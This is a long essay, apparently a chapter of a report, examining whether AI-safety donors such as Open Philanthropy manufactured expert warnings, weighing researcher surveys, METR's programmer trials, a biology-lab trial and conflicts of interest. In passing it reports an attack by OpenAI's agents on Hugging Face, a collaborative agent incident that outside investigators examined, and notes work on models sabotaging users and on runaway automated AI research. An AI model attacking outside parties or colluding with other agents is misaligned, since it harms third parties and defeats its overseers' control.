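Russell and Tegmark published their warning in a 2014 newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. Open Philanthropy later gave $5.6 million to start a centre under Russell at Berkeley. His reputation hardly depended on it. But the centre trains doctoral students, some of whom may have become AI risk specialists because of it, and a table of professors' dates leaves them out.

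Bostrom and Christiano had also written about the danger before the grants in the table, so the natural reading is that funders chose people who were already concerned. But Bostrom had a rich patron early on. A gift from James Martin, a technology writer interested in the future generally, helped open Bostrom's Oxford institute in 2005.

Two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, paid for Yudkowsky's institute in 2000, when he wanted to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible. He then decided that such AI would be dangerous. Their money gave a man without a degree a full-time career, but his new view undercut their original purpose in giving it.

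Hendrycks has credited advice from 80,000 Hours with turning him towards AI safety, although he doesn't call himself an effective altruist. He also had a reputation of his own among machine-learning researchers, many of whom used his methods and tests. Cotra comes closest to what critics mean by a manufactured expert. She wrote her best-known work, a 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy, as an employee of the foundation that wanted the forecast. But she had co-founded the effective altruism group at Berkeley before the foundation hired her, according to The Stanford Review, so it may have hired someone who already shared its outlook.

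If an expert warned about AI risk before receiving a grant, the grant probably didn't create the opinion, but money can still amplify it. Dates also don't show indirect influence. Hinton took no known grant, but the arguments circulating by 2023 may have been sharper because donors had paid other people to develop them. A researcher could measure amplification by counting an expert's press mentions and invitations to testify before and after the first grant, then comparing them with those of an equally eminent colleague who never received a grant.

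### The extinction statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, published the best-known joint warning, a single sentence that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Safety donors had already funded the centre. In 2022 Open Philanthropy granted it about $5.2 million, and it received about $6.5 million from FTX.

Many of the signatories had no such funding. Hinton and Bengio headed the list, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* also names Sam Altman, Daniela Amodei and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. Company executives may have had commercial motives for signing, as critics on the left suspect, but they didn't need a grant from a non-profit. The donors paid the staff who collected Hinton's signature, but that didn't create his opinion.

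The money did pay for coordination. Somebody had to draft a sentence short enough for hundreds of people to accept, gather the names and release them to the press together. The same number of separate opinions would have attracted much less attention. FLI had organised that year's pause letter, so donors contributed a good deal to the public's impression of experts speaking together, even where they hadn't shaped the experts' opinions.

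The statement is weak evidence of what the field thought. Someone could sign it sincerely whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 90 percent. The list of signatories also includes only people who agreed. In a field with tens of thousands of researchers, an organiser could find several hundred willing to sign even if most of their colleagues did not share their concern.

A fairer test starts from a list compiled for another reason, such as the winners of the 2018 Turing Award, though there were only three. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement, and Yann LeCun did not. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that LeCun considers the probability of an AI catastrophe effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent. At the time, LeCun worked for Meta, which was developing AI, so his dissent wasn't free of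 financial interests either.

### Surveys of researchers whom no donor picked

Surveys apply the same method to thousands of people, but interested parties have run some of the best-known ones. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported an early survey from Bostrom's own institute. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050.

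AI Impacts, a research group, has since run larger surveys, led by Katja Grace, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported, so its funding comes from the same movement as many of the disputed experts. But it did not recruit its respondents from that movement. For the 2023 survey, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals.

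Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, with answers from 2,778 researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers.

The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. A Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the results. The most useful comparison is with *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a University College London team that has no known money from AI safety donors. It asked researchers an open-ended question about their worries.

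| | AI Impacts | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | December 2024 | June and July 2024 |
| People invited | 19,874 authors at six leading venues | 99,516 authors of AI preprints |
| Response | 2,052 replies (10%) | 7,595 started (7.6%), 5,318 finished (5.3%) |
| Answers analysed | 1,580 | 4,260 |
| Question | How likely is it that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
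| Main result | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | 3.4% named existential risk |

In the AI Impacts survey, 51 percent of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent at 25 percent or more. Critics and defenders could each cite the survey they prefer, but as Portfolio points out, someone can see a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and still worry most about disinformation. The AI Impacts responses fit this pattern. When asked about the next 30 years, 83 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while only 46 percent thought so about powerful AI with badly set goals.

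The 3.4 percent also looks less small next to the other answers to the open question. Malicious use came first with just 10.6 percent, because researchers named dozens of different worries. Another 4 percent named alignment and control, meaning keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human direction. Adding existential risk brings the total to as much as 7.4 percent, slightly more than named job loss, though one answer could count in both categories. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, cautions that the 3 percent figure gives an incomplete picture. She thinks the language of existential risk has become more mainstream, but that the risk itself remains a small part of what researchers worry about.

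O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 87 percent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 percent thought the risks were greater. This too is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since someone may expect large benefits and also see a one-in-ten chance of disaster. An earlier academic survey, which the London team cites, classified 41 percent of 2,352 AI scientists as seeing both high risks and high benefits.

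So neither survey supports the impression that most AI researchers think chiefly about extinction, though the AI Impacts survey does show that many of them don't dismiss it. If that result is sound, the donors didn't manufacture the view that the risk is real, but they may have given it much more prominence than researchers do.

### Can we trust the AI Impacts figures?

Low response rates are a problem for both teams. In December 2024, 10 percent of the people invited replied. If 51 percent of those who replied gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10 percent, they make up only about 5 percent of everyone invited. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5 to 95 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

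Neither extreme is likely. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95 percent of people who answered at least one question finished the survey, so the questions about extinction can't have driven many away. She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more eager to take part. But only about 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and some of those presumably worked on other things.

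Her best evidence comes from people who had thought about that subject little or not at all. In 2023 their median estimate was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample. This makes it hard to argue that activists produced the result, but it also makes the number less impressive as expert judgement, because people who have barely considered a question may be choosing a small round number out of habit more than from any knowledge of AI. In Goldman's terms, these respondents have objective expertise in building AI systems, but nobody has shown that it extends to forecasting catastrophes.

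Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts tried several wordings and found medians of 5 or 10 percent each time, so a single loaded phrase doesn't explain the results. But every version was about extinction or something close to it, and someone who had never considered the subject might hesitate to write zero. Dietterich received a research grant from FLI in 2015, so at least one safety donor has paid for work by a scientist who objects to this framing.

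Grace also answers the charge that her group slants its results to please funders. She writes that money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of what the group raised for the survey went to paying respondents about $50 each, to reduce bias in who replied. This is a reasonable reply to a suspicion of dishonesty, but it doesn't address how funding affects the choice of subject. Donors who worry about extinction will pay for a survey about it, and journalists will then have an estimate of that risk and none for many others.

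The London team, O'Donovan and colleagues, also has a viewpoint. It calls its result a corrective to the long-term, speculative focus of AI safety, and criticises AI Impacts for treating researchers as people who can foresee the future. Grace replies that the London team's response rate was actually 4 percent and that it excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. Her 4 percent is right if we count only the 4,260 answers the team analysed. Both teams therefore relied on a small minority of the people they invited, and the London team admits that people who like answering such questions may differ from their colleagues.

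### Did researchers' opinions follow the money?

AI Impacts' repeated surveys also provide a rough test of whether donors changed the wider field's opinions. In 2016, the year Open Philanthropy began its programme on AI risk, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was already 5 percent. In 2023, after the foundation had spent $330 million, the median was the same. If the money had converted large numbers of AI researchers, the median should have risen.

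This is fairly good evidence against creation on a large scale, though the test is crude. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, so the respondents came from a broader group. If most people choose 1, 5 or 10 percent, opinions can also shift quite a lot before the median moves.

The same bluntness may exaggerate the rise in concern between 2023 and 2024. The median answer to the extinction question doubled from 5 to 10 percent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. When answers cluster on round numbers, a median can jump from 5 to 10 once slightly more than half the respondents choose 10 or above. The response rate also fell from 15 to 10 percent. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but it would be misleading to say that their worry doubled.

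Advances in AI may explain some of the increase. In 2022 the median researcher gave an even chance that by 2059 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. ChatGPT appeared between the first two surveys, and shorter forecasts may make a danger seem more pressing. But the funded campaigns and the 2023 statement fell in the same period, so the surveys can't separate the effect of new AI systems from that of publicity.

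Growing concern did not produce agreement about what to do. In the 2024 survey, 34 percent of respondents preferred faster development over the next five years, 34 percent preferred slower development and 29 percent preferred the current pace. If donors were trying to persuade researchers to slow down, they had not persuaded most of them by then. More than 70 percent favoured more safety research, but people can easily support that whatever pace of development they prefer.

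In October, after the events of summer 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AI that improves itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30 percent found this very plausible, 33 percent somewhat plausible and 8 percent not plausible at all. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, and "plausible" can mean anything from a remote possibility to a strong expectation.

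Surveys of smaller groups are easier to misread. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a talk at Harvard a version of the AI Impacts question. The average answer before the talk was 50.5 percent, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. People who attend a talk on AI risk are not typical. A reporter who looks for experts at such events would get a similarly distorted picture, even if nobody there had received a grant.

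*Why do Experts Disagree* offers familiarity with AI safety as a possible explanation for differences among experts. In its survey, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and those who worried least were also the least familiar with basic safety concepts. Knowledge may lead to concern, as defenders can conclude, but it is just as possible that concern leads people to read the safety literature, while researchers who find the premise silly don't bother. A study could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same reading to a random half of a group of researchers and later questioning them all.

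### Company staff who warned or left in 2026

Employees of AI companies are a different kind of test, because they gain from rapid progress through their salaries and often through shares. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, 1,300 AI company employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", the slowdown letter that donor-funded non-profits had helped organise.

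The letter is better evidence of sincere concern than the 2023 statement, since the signatories asked for something that could cost them money. Their risk was still limited, because if a government slows every company at once, no employee's firm falls behind its rivals. They also signed as a group, which makes it harder for an employer to punish any one of them. Like any petition, the letter doesn't show how many colleagues read it and disagreed.

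Resigning is a greater sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to International Business Times, he wrote that AI developers' fear of extinction was sincere, not a marketing stunt, and that executives sounded sensible in the press while expressing fear in private. His resignation is good evidence of his own beliefs but weaker evidence of everyone else's, because he described private conversations that outsiders can't check.

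Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, partly confirmed the account. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he affirmed Coxon's concern and said he saw a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction within the next decade. Tom's Hardware put his estimate in a headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Hubinger still worked at the company, so he had something to lose by embarrassing it. But he had earlier done research at Yudkowsky's institute, so his company salary doesn't place him outside the donor-funded world.

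The same caution applies to Christiano. After Coxon's resignation, he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). He had already been worried for more than a decade, so he is not a new convert, though his statement shows that he now thinks the danger is closer.

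Robert O'Callahan's case is more informative. He was a Google engineer working on chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he resigned because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He wasn't a safety researcher, and no safety donor is known to have paid him. But his brief announcement doesn't show that he expected a catastrophe, since someone can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or politics.

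Zvi Mowshowitz, who reported the resignation on his blog, thezvi, argues that the companies can't be using fear as marketing, since they discourage their staff from talking about it. Palisade Research, a safety non-profit, had just released interviews about existential risk with current and former laboratory employees, and most of those willing to speak had already left. This counts against the idea that the companies orchestrate every warning. It doesn't rule out marketing by executives, because a company may want its chief executive to speak carefully about danger and its engineers to keep quiet. Mowshowitz has also evaluated grants for safety donors, so he is not a neutral judge.

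We can't infer what most employees think from a handful of resignations. The big companies have thousands of staff, and reporters notice an engineer who leaves with a warning far more than one who leaves to start a business. Leaving may also be less of a sacrifice than it looks, since Coefficient Giving wants to fund company employees who set up their own safety organisations. Coxon is unlikely to have left for money, since he pledged to donate his equity, but others who left may have had attractive offers.

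The London survey suggests that company researchers weren't unusually alarmed in 2024. Karanam reports that about the same small share of people in industry and academia named existential risk, and that people in firms were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. The events of 2026 may have changed that. One sign is a September paper whose 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses the possibility that automating AI research could set off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI abilities.

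The paper also involved a similar mix of people to the 2023 statement. Its first author works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy has funded, and its co-authors include Hinton and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Horvitz and Barto had made their reputations long before any safety donor existed, so donors may have helped bring such a group together but could not have made its senior members famous. Finding out whether the colleagues of Pachocki and Clark agree with them would require an independent, anonymous survey of the companies' staff to which most of them replied.

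## Whether the funded work passes tests the funder does not set

Donors didn't make Hinton or Barto eminent, but many research organisations depend on donations, and the claim that money follows merit has to hold for them too. How carefully donors choose them is some evidence of their merit, but how outsiders judge their work is better evidence.

### How a grant gets approved

Coefficient Giving said in September 2026 that one grantmaker investigates a proposal, and that a typical grant then needs approval from only one other person. The foundation has also shortened its investigations and dropped some steps, especially for proposals it considers clearly good enough. It approved funding for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

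That is less reckless than it sounds, because other mathematicians had already judged Tsimerman's ability when they gave him the Fields Medal. They hadn't judged whether his institute would produce useful safety research, and 12 days is a short time to find out. Coefficient is hurrying because it thinks AI may transform the world within a few years, in which case slow decisions would do harm too. But critics doubt that judgement, so they are unlikely to accept it as a reason for fewer checks.

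Coefficient also considers it part of its job to help create organisations it thinks should exist. A new organisation has no achievements to judge, so the donor has to bet on the founders and their plan. This leaves more room for the donor's own opinions than a long publication record would.

Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on outside recommenders. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, described evaluating applications as "highly time constrained" in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. He spent well over the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He remained mainly interested in people who were "helping ensure AI does not kill everyone", so an able researcher who thought AI was very unlikely to kill everyone would have had little to offer him.

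Mowshowitz is candid about this and tells readers to follow their own priorities instead of his. He lives on anonymous support with essentially no conditions, and says his benefactors never try to influence his decisions. Money without conditions puts less pressure on a writer than a grant that is up for renewal, but readers can't check his account because they don't know who the benefactors are.

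Public science agencies usually consult more people. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, normally assigns an application to about three reviewers before a larger panel scores it. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that the agency had funded and found that projects with better scores produced more papers and citations. A year later Ferric Fang and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, among applications scored in the best fifth, the scores did little to predict which projects would be most productive. Neither team could tell what the rejected applicants would have achieved.

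Reviewers also disagree with one another. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and the second rejected more than half of the papers the first accepted.

So two well-informed grantmakers may not choose much worse than a panel would. The bigger difference is whether anyone else corrects their mistakes. Suppose a sceptical researcher has a 30 percent chance of a grant from any one funder. If three funders judge independently, the chance of at least one grant is 66 percent (1 − 0.7³). If all three follow the same adviser, it stays at 30 percent. One foundation supplied about 70 percent of philanthropic AI safety money in 2025, so the field was closer to the second case.

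### Experienced programmers who slowed down

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, produced the best-known finding that makes AI look less alarming. Its trial report names no funder, but METR's published list of supporters includes people from the trading firm Jane Street, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Longview's pooled fund, the British government's AI Security Institute and donors advised by Tallinn's fund. The list doesn't name Coefficient, though it ends with "many others". Before the trial, METR announced its first large institutional backing in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The money came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR has accepted no money from AI companies.

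For the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers and paid them $150 an hour to work on software they knew well, having contributed to it for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one. Most of those who used AI chose the Cursor code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

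Tasks took the programmers 19 percent longer with AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside forecasters were even further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39 percent and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

Screen recordings suggest why. With AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and more writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions.

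The trial was small, and the programmers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and warned that the result might not apply to newer models or to people working on unfamiliar code.

The way METR published the result is better evidence of its independence than the result itself. METR (2025) explained that many of its researchers thought AI was advancing quickly and worried that humanity was unprepared. The slowdown was also in some tension with METR's earlier finding that AI could complete software tasks that take people an hour or two. The staff considered playing down the slowdown and emphasising how badly the programmers had judged their own speed. They decided that they should report a real, measured effect clearly, and put the slowdown in the title of the main chart.

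METR's finding about 2025 coding tools is good evidence that researchers worried about AI can report an unwelcome result. It is a fairly easy test, though, because a donor who fears what AI might do by 2030 has no reason to punish a finding about current tools. Publishing evidence that loss of control is unlikely would take more independence.

The slowdown did not last. METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered more than 800 tasks.

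| Programmers | Tools from | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people | August 2025 onwards | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 onwards | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, although METR had also cut the rate to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR thought AI now probably did speed up programmers, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

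Critics of AI safety can no longer cite the first trial as evidence that AI tools don't help programmers. METR has worried staff and could have announced an 18 percent gain, but it told readers not to rely on that figure, which still counts in its favour.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Some AI safety researchers fear that chatbots could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this fear with harmless materials. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The rest could use only the internet.

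The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. People with AI did better on four of five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the results, estimated that people with AI succeeded about 1.4 times as often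 on a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

The trial was much more informative about the forecasters. Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) expected 12 percent of those without AI to complete the core tasks and 27 percent of those with it. That would have been about 21 of the 77 people with AI, but only four succeeded. As in METR's first trial, the experts greatly overestimated how useful AI would be. Two trials don't establish a general tendency, but they show that people who know a great deal about AI can still be wrong about what others can do with it.

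The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation paid for the trial. AI companies founded the Forum, and they benefit if people think their products give little help to bioterrorists. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which assessed the risks of publishing and approved publication. Hong and colleagues write that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the study. Still, it is awkward for a sponsor to sit on a board that can stop publication, even when the board exists to keep dangerous details out of print.

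The researchers did protect the result in other ways. They registered their main measure before participants started work, and their analysis plan after the trial had begun but before they knew who had used AI. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. One of the two senior authors, Luca Righetti, also worked at METR, so at least one person from the AI safety field published a result that many of its members would not have predicted. The trial is good evidence that such researchers will publish a null result, but weaker evidence that they would publish a result that hurt the companies.

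Hong and colleagues also caution that their figures may not describe the worst case, since models and users keep improving. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with 2026 models.

### A donor's panel that disagrees with the donor

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how well people predict the future. Open Philanthropy gave $1.07 million to help create FRI's panel of AI experts, according to *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*. The foundation had already supported planning work by FRI's chief scientist, Philip Tetlock. *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* records that it then recommended $6.3 million for wider research on forecasting. One stated aim of that research was to reduce existential risk.

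In June 2026 FRI published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on a survey conducted in April and May. It used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

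Coefficient, by contrast, has a team that plans for AI to transform the world within a few years. The two forecasts are about somewhat different things, since AI could change the world before it beats top professionals at everything. Even so, this is the clearest example here of a safety donor funding work whose answer fits poorly with the donor's own expectations.

The forecast is also less reassuring than it looks. Multiplying 80 percent by one half gives roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, although medians from a group of forecasters don't combine exactly this way. Someone who expects AI in 2050 may still think it dangerous. FRI itself has reported that recent results on AI tests suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel may well be wrong, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have got the answer it wanted from the work it funded.

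Three unwelcome findings rule out the crudest version of the charge, that donors get only what they want to hear. They can't show how often funded researchers reach such findings, or whether others went unpublished.

### Who checks the work and who uses it

Both trials first appeared as preprints, which researchers release without waiting for a journal's referees. This is normal in machine learning, and the authors asked for comments. Becker and colleagues thank more than two dozen reviewers, including Ernest Davis, a computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI's abilities, and Ajeya Cotra, who had worked for Open Philanthropy for years and has since joined METR. But authors can ignore reviewers they choose themselves, while a journal's referees can recommend rejection.

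Writers with no obvious interest in extinction risk have taken the programming trial seriously. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, calls it the first independent randomised trial among the studies reviewed. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) cites it as an important counterpoint to more favourable studies. Sean Goedecke, a blogger who often complains about research on AI, praised it in *METR's AI productivity study is really good* for testing up-to-date tools.

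But praise and citation are poor substitutes for checking. *Vibe Coding* also reports that METR's second experiment left the estimate for the original programmers "essentially unchanged", although the estimate had moved from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster. Another favourable review appeared on Second Thoughts, a site run by Steve Newman. METR lists a Steve Newman among its donors, and the trial report thanks someone of that name for close review. The praise may be deserved, but readers shouldn't count it as an outside opinion.

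Replication is a stricter test, and METR has made it easier by releasing the data from both experiments. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) uses these data to estimate that AI made programmers between 5 and 25 percent faster, depending on the tasks and people, under assumptions chosen to lean towards large benefits. This reanalysis checks METR's arithmetic and assumptions, but a true replication would need new programmers.

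Other teams have run trials, but few resemble METR's. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of AI and programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised. Nine measured the time a task took, four counted saved changes to the code and one counted lines written. AI can increase the amount of code without saving time, so a study that counts lines can't confirm or refute one that measures time.

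Governments and companies use METR's work too. METR advises the European AI Office under a paid contract and works with Britain's AI Security Institute. METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage their users, and OpenAI's methods for testing an openly released model. METR says many AI developers have adopted safety policies based on an approach it prototyped.

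This is some evidence in the work's favor, since these customers need methods that work and could have gone elsewhere. But the British institute is also one of METR's donors, and companies may like an outside evaluator because its approval is good publicity. The programming trial is more persuasive, because people who think AI is overhyped could use its result to argue against the worries of METR's own staff. House legislators complained in 2023 that safety groups often failed to provide evidence. That complaint doesn't apply to either trial, though it could still apply to forecasts of catastrophe, which nobody can test in this way.

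### Who chose the question

A donor can leave the answer to the researchers and still choose what they study. *Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark* records a $100,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to FRI for a test of how well language models forecast. FRI and its partner laboratory got the money through a call for projects that would measure AI agents on "consequential real-world tasks", so the donor had set the subject before it picked the researchers.

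Public agencies issue such calls too, but the effect is bigger in AI safety because so much of the money comes from one source. The biology trial tested whether chatbots help beginners towards making a virus, but not whether they help a hospital laboratory make fewer mistakes. As with the surveys about extinction, the public may learn much more about AI's dangers than about its benefits, even if half of the studies are reassuring.

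Epoch AI, which Coefficient funds, tries to guard against this. Before it accepts a partner, it asks whether the question matters for the future of AI, whether it can publish the work and whether it will have full editorial independence. These are sensible questions, but a funder can cause trouble without changing a result. Epoch built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, with money from OpenAI. In January 2025 TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* reported complaints that Epoch had been slow to disclose the funding.

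By then, OpenAI had announced its o3 model's score on the test. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until finishing its own evaluation. The problem came from an AI company's money, which should worry anyone who hopes more industry funding would make the field more independent.

### Evaluating a friend's company

Evaluators of AI companies face a harder conflict of interest, because they need the companies' cooperation. METR doesn't take the companies' money, but it makes significant use of free access to their models. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw that access.

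In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, listed free access among the organization's conflicting incentives. At the time, METR was also open to donations from AI company employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It has since ruled out gifts from employees of the leading AI companies. The stricter rule will matter more if those employees start donating large sums from their shares.

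The outside investigators who examined the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face took no payment from OpenAI, in line with their standard policy (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt, who works for Redwood, took part under a contract with METR, according to the opening of the report as reposted by beSpacific. Donors therefore paid for the inquiry indirectly, through METR's and Redwood's budgets.

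Some of those donors, including Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. METR receives money through recommendations from Tallinn's fund and has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, co-wrote a METR test of how well AI does AI research.

Open Philanthropy forbade its staff to trade shares in companies on a restricted list, or to trade on confidential information. Such a rule can stop grantmakers from profiting on inside knowledge, but it doesn't address their fondness for old colleagues. Alexander Berger told Semafor, as TNW reported, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and he is right that Anthropic doesn't finance Coefficient. The worry is that the people who run Anthropic, the people who assess it and the people who fund those assessors have known one another for years.

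METR promises that when it reports on a company, it will disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove, which at least lets readers adjust for it. There is no known case of METR or Redwood going easy on Anthropic, but hardly anyone outside the companies has the access needed to check.

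## Who pays for the rival experts

People who study bias in AI or argue for developing it faster also need funding. Some of it comes from foundations with no AI business, and some from companies whose products they write about.

### The foundations behind AI ethics

In November 2023, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, pledged more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Two years later, ten foundations, including those three, started Humanity AI and promised $500 million over five years. The pledges may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

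Humanity AI has promised an average of $100 million a year. AI safety received more than five times as much from philanthropists in 2025, according to the informal tally of funders, and may receive 18 times as much in 2026. The comparison is rough because the foundations also make separate grants and universities pay many ethics researchers. But even if other grants doubled the $100 million, AI safety would still have received well over twice as much in 2025.

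Much of Humanity AI's money won't go to experts in the usual sense. In September 2026 it offered $10 million for projects on education, work and the arts, to be led by the affected communities. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) invites people "who have not typically seen themselves as playing a role" in shaping AI's effects. If Coefficient Giving had written that line, critics would probably quote it as proof that the funder was manufacturing experts. The grants are meant to create a new group of participants by bringing in people with no earlier record on AI. The foundations would answer that teachers are already authorities on what AI does to a classroom. That is fair, but teachers may know little about how to regulate AI.

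The call also selects by subject. Someone who thinks extinction is the most important issue would struggle to fit a proposal into those three areas. Humanity AI (2026) prioritizes projects that use open models over those that use closed ones, which takes a side in an ongoing dispute about AI policy.

The best-known ethics institutes are small. After Google forced her out, Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. Redwood Research's November 2025 grant was ten times as large. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, has also relied on foundations, though its total funding is harder to establish. When Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it in 2017, they worked at Microsoft and Google.

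Gebru had published influential research on bias in face recognition by 2018, so foundation money didn't create her views or her reputation. Foundations funded an institute for her after she lost her job. Donors later funded one for Yoshua Bengio, and the same reasoning applies to him because his early work also came before that funding.

The donors to the two camps also overlap. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and has supported METR. Another Humanity AI member, Mozilla, gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser. A critic who mapped every financial connection could easily place Mozilla's grantees in Google's network, but that wouldn't make them spokespeople for Google.

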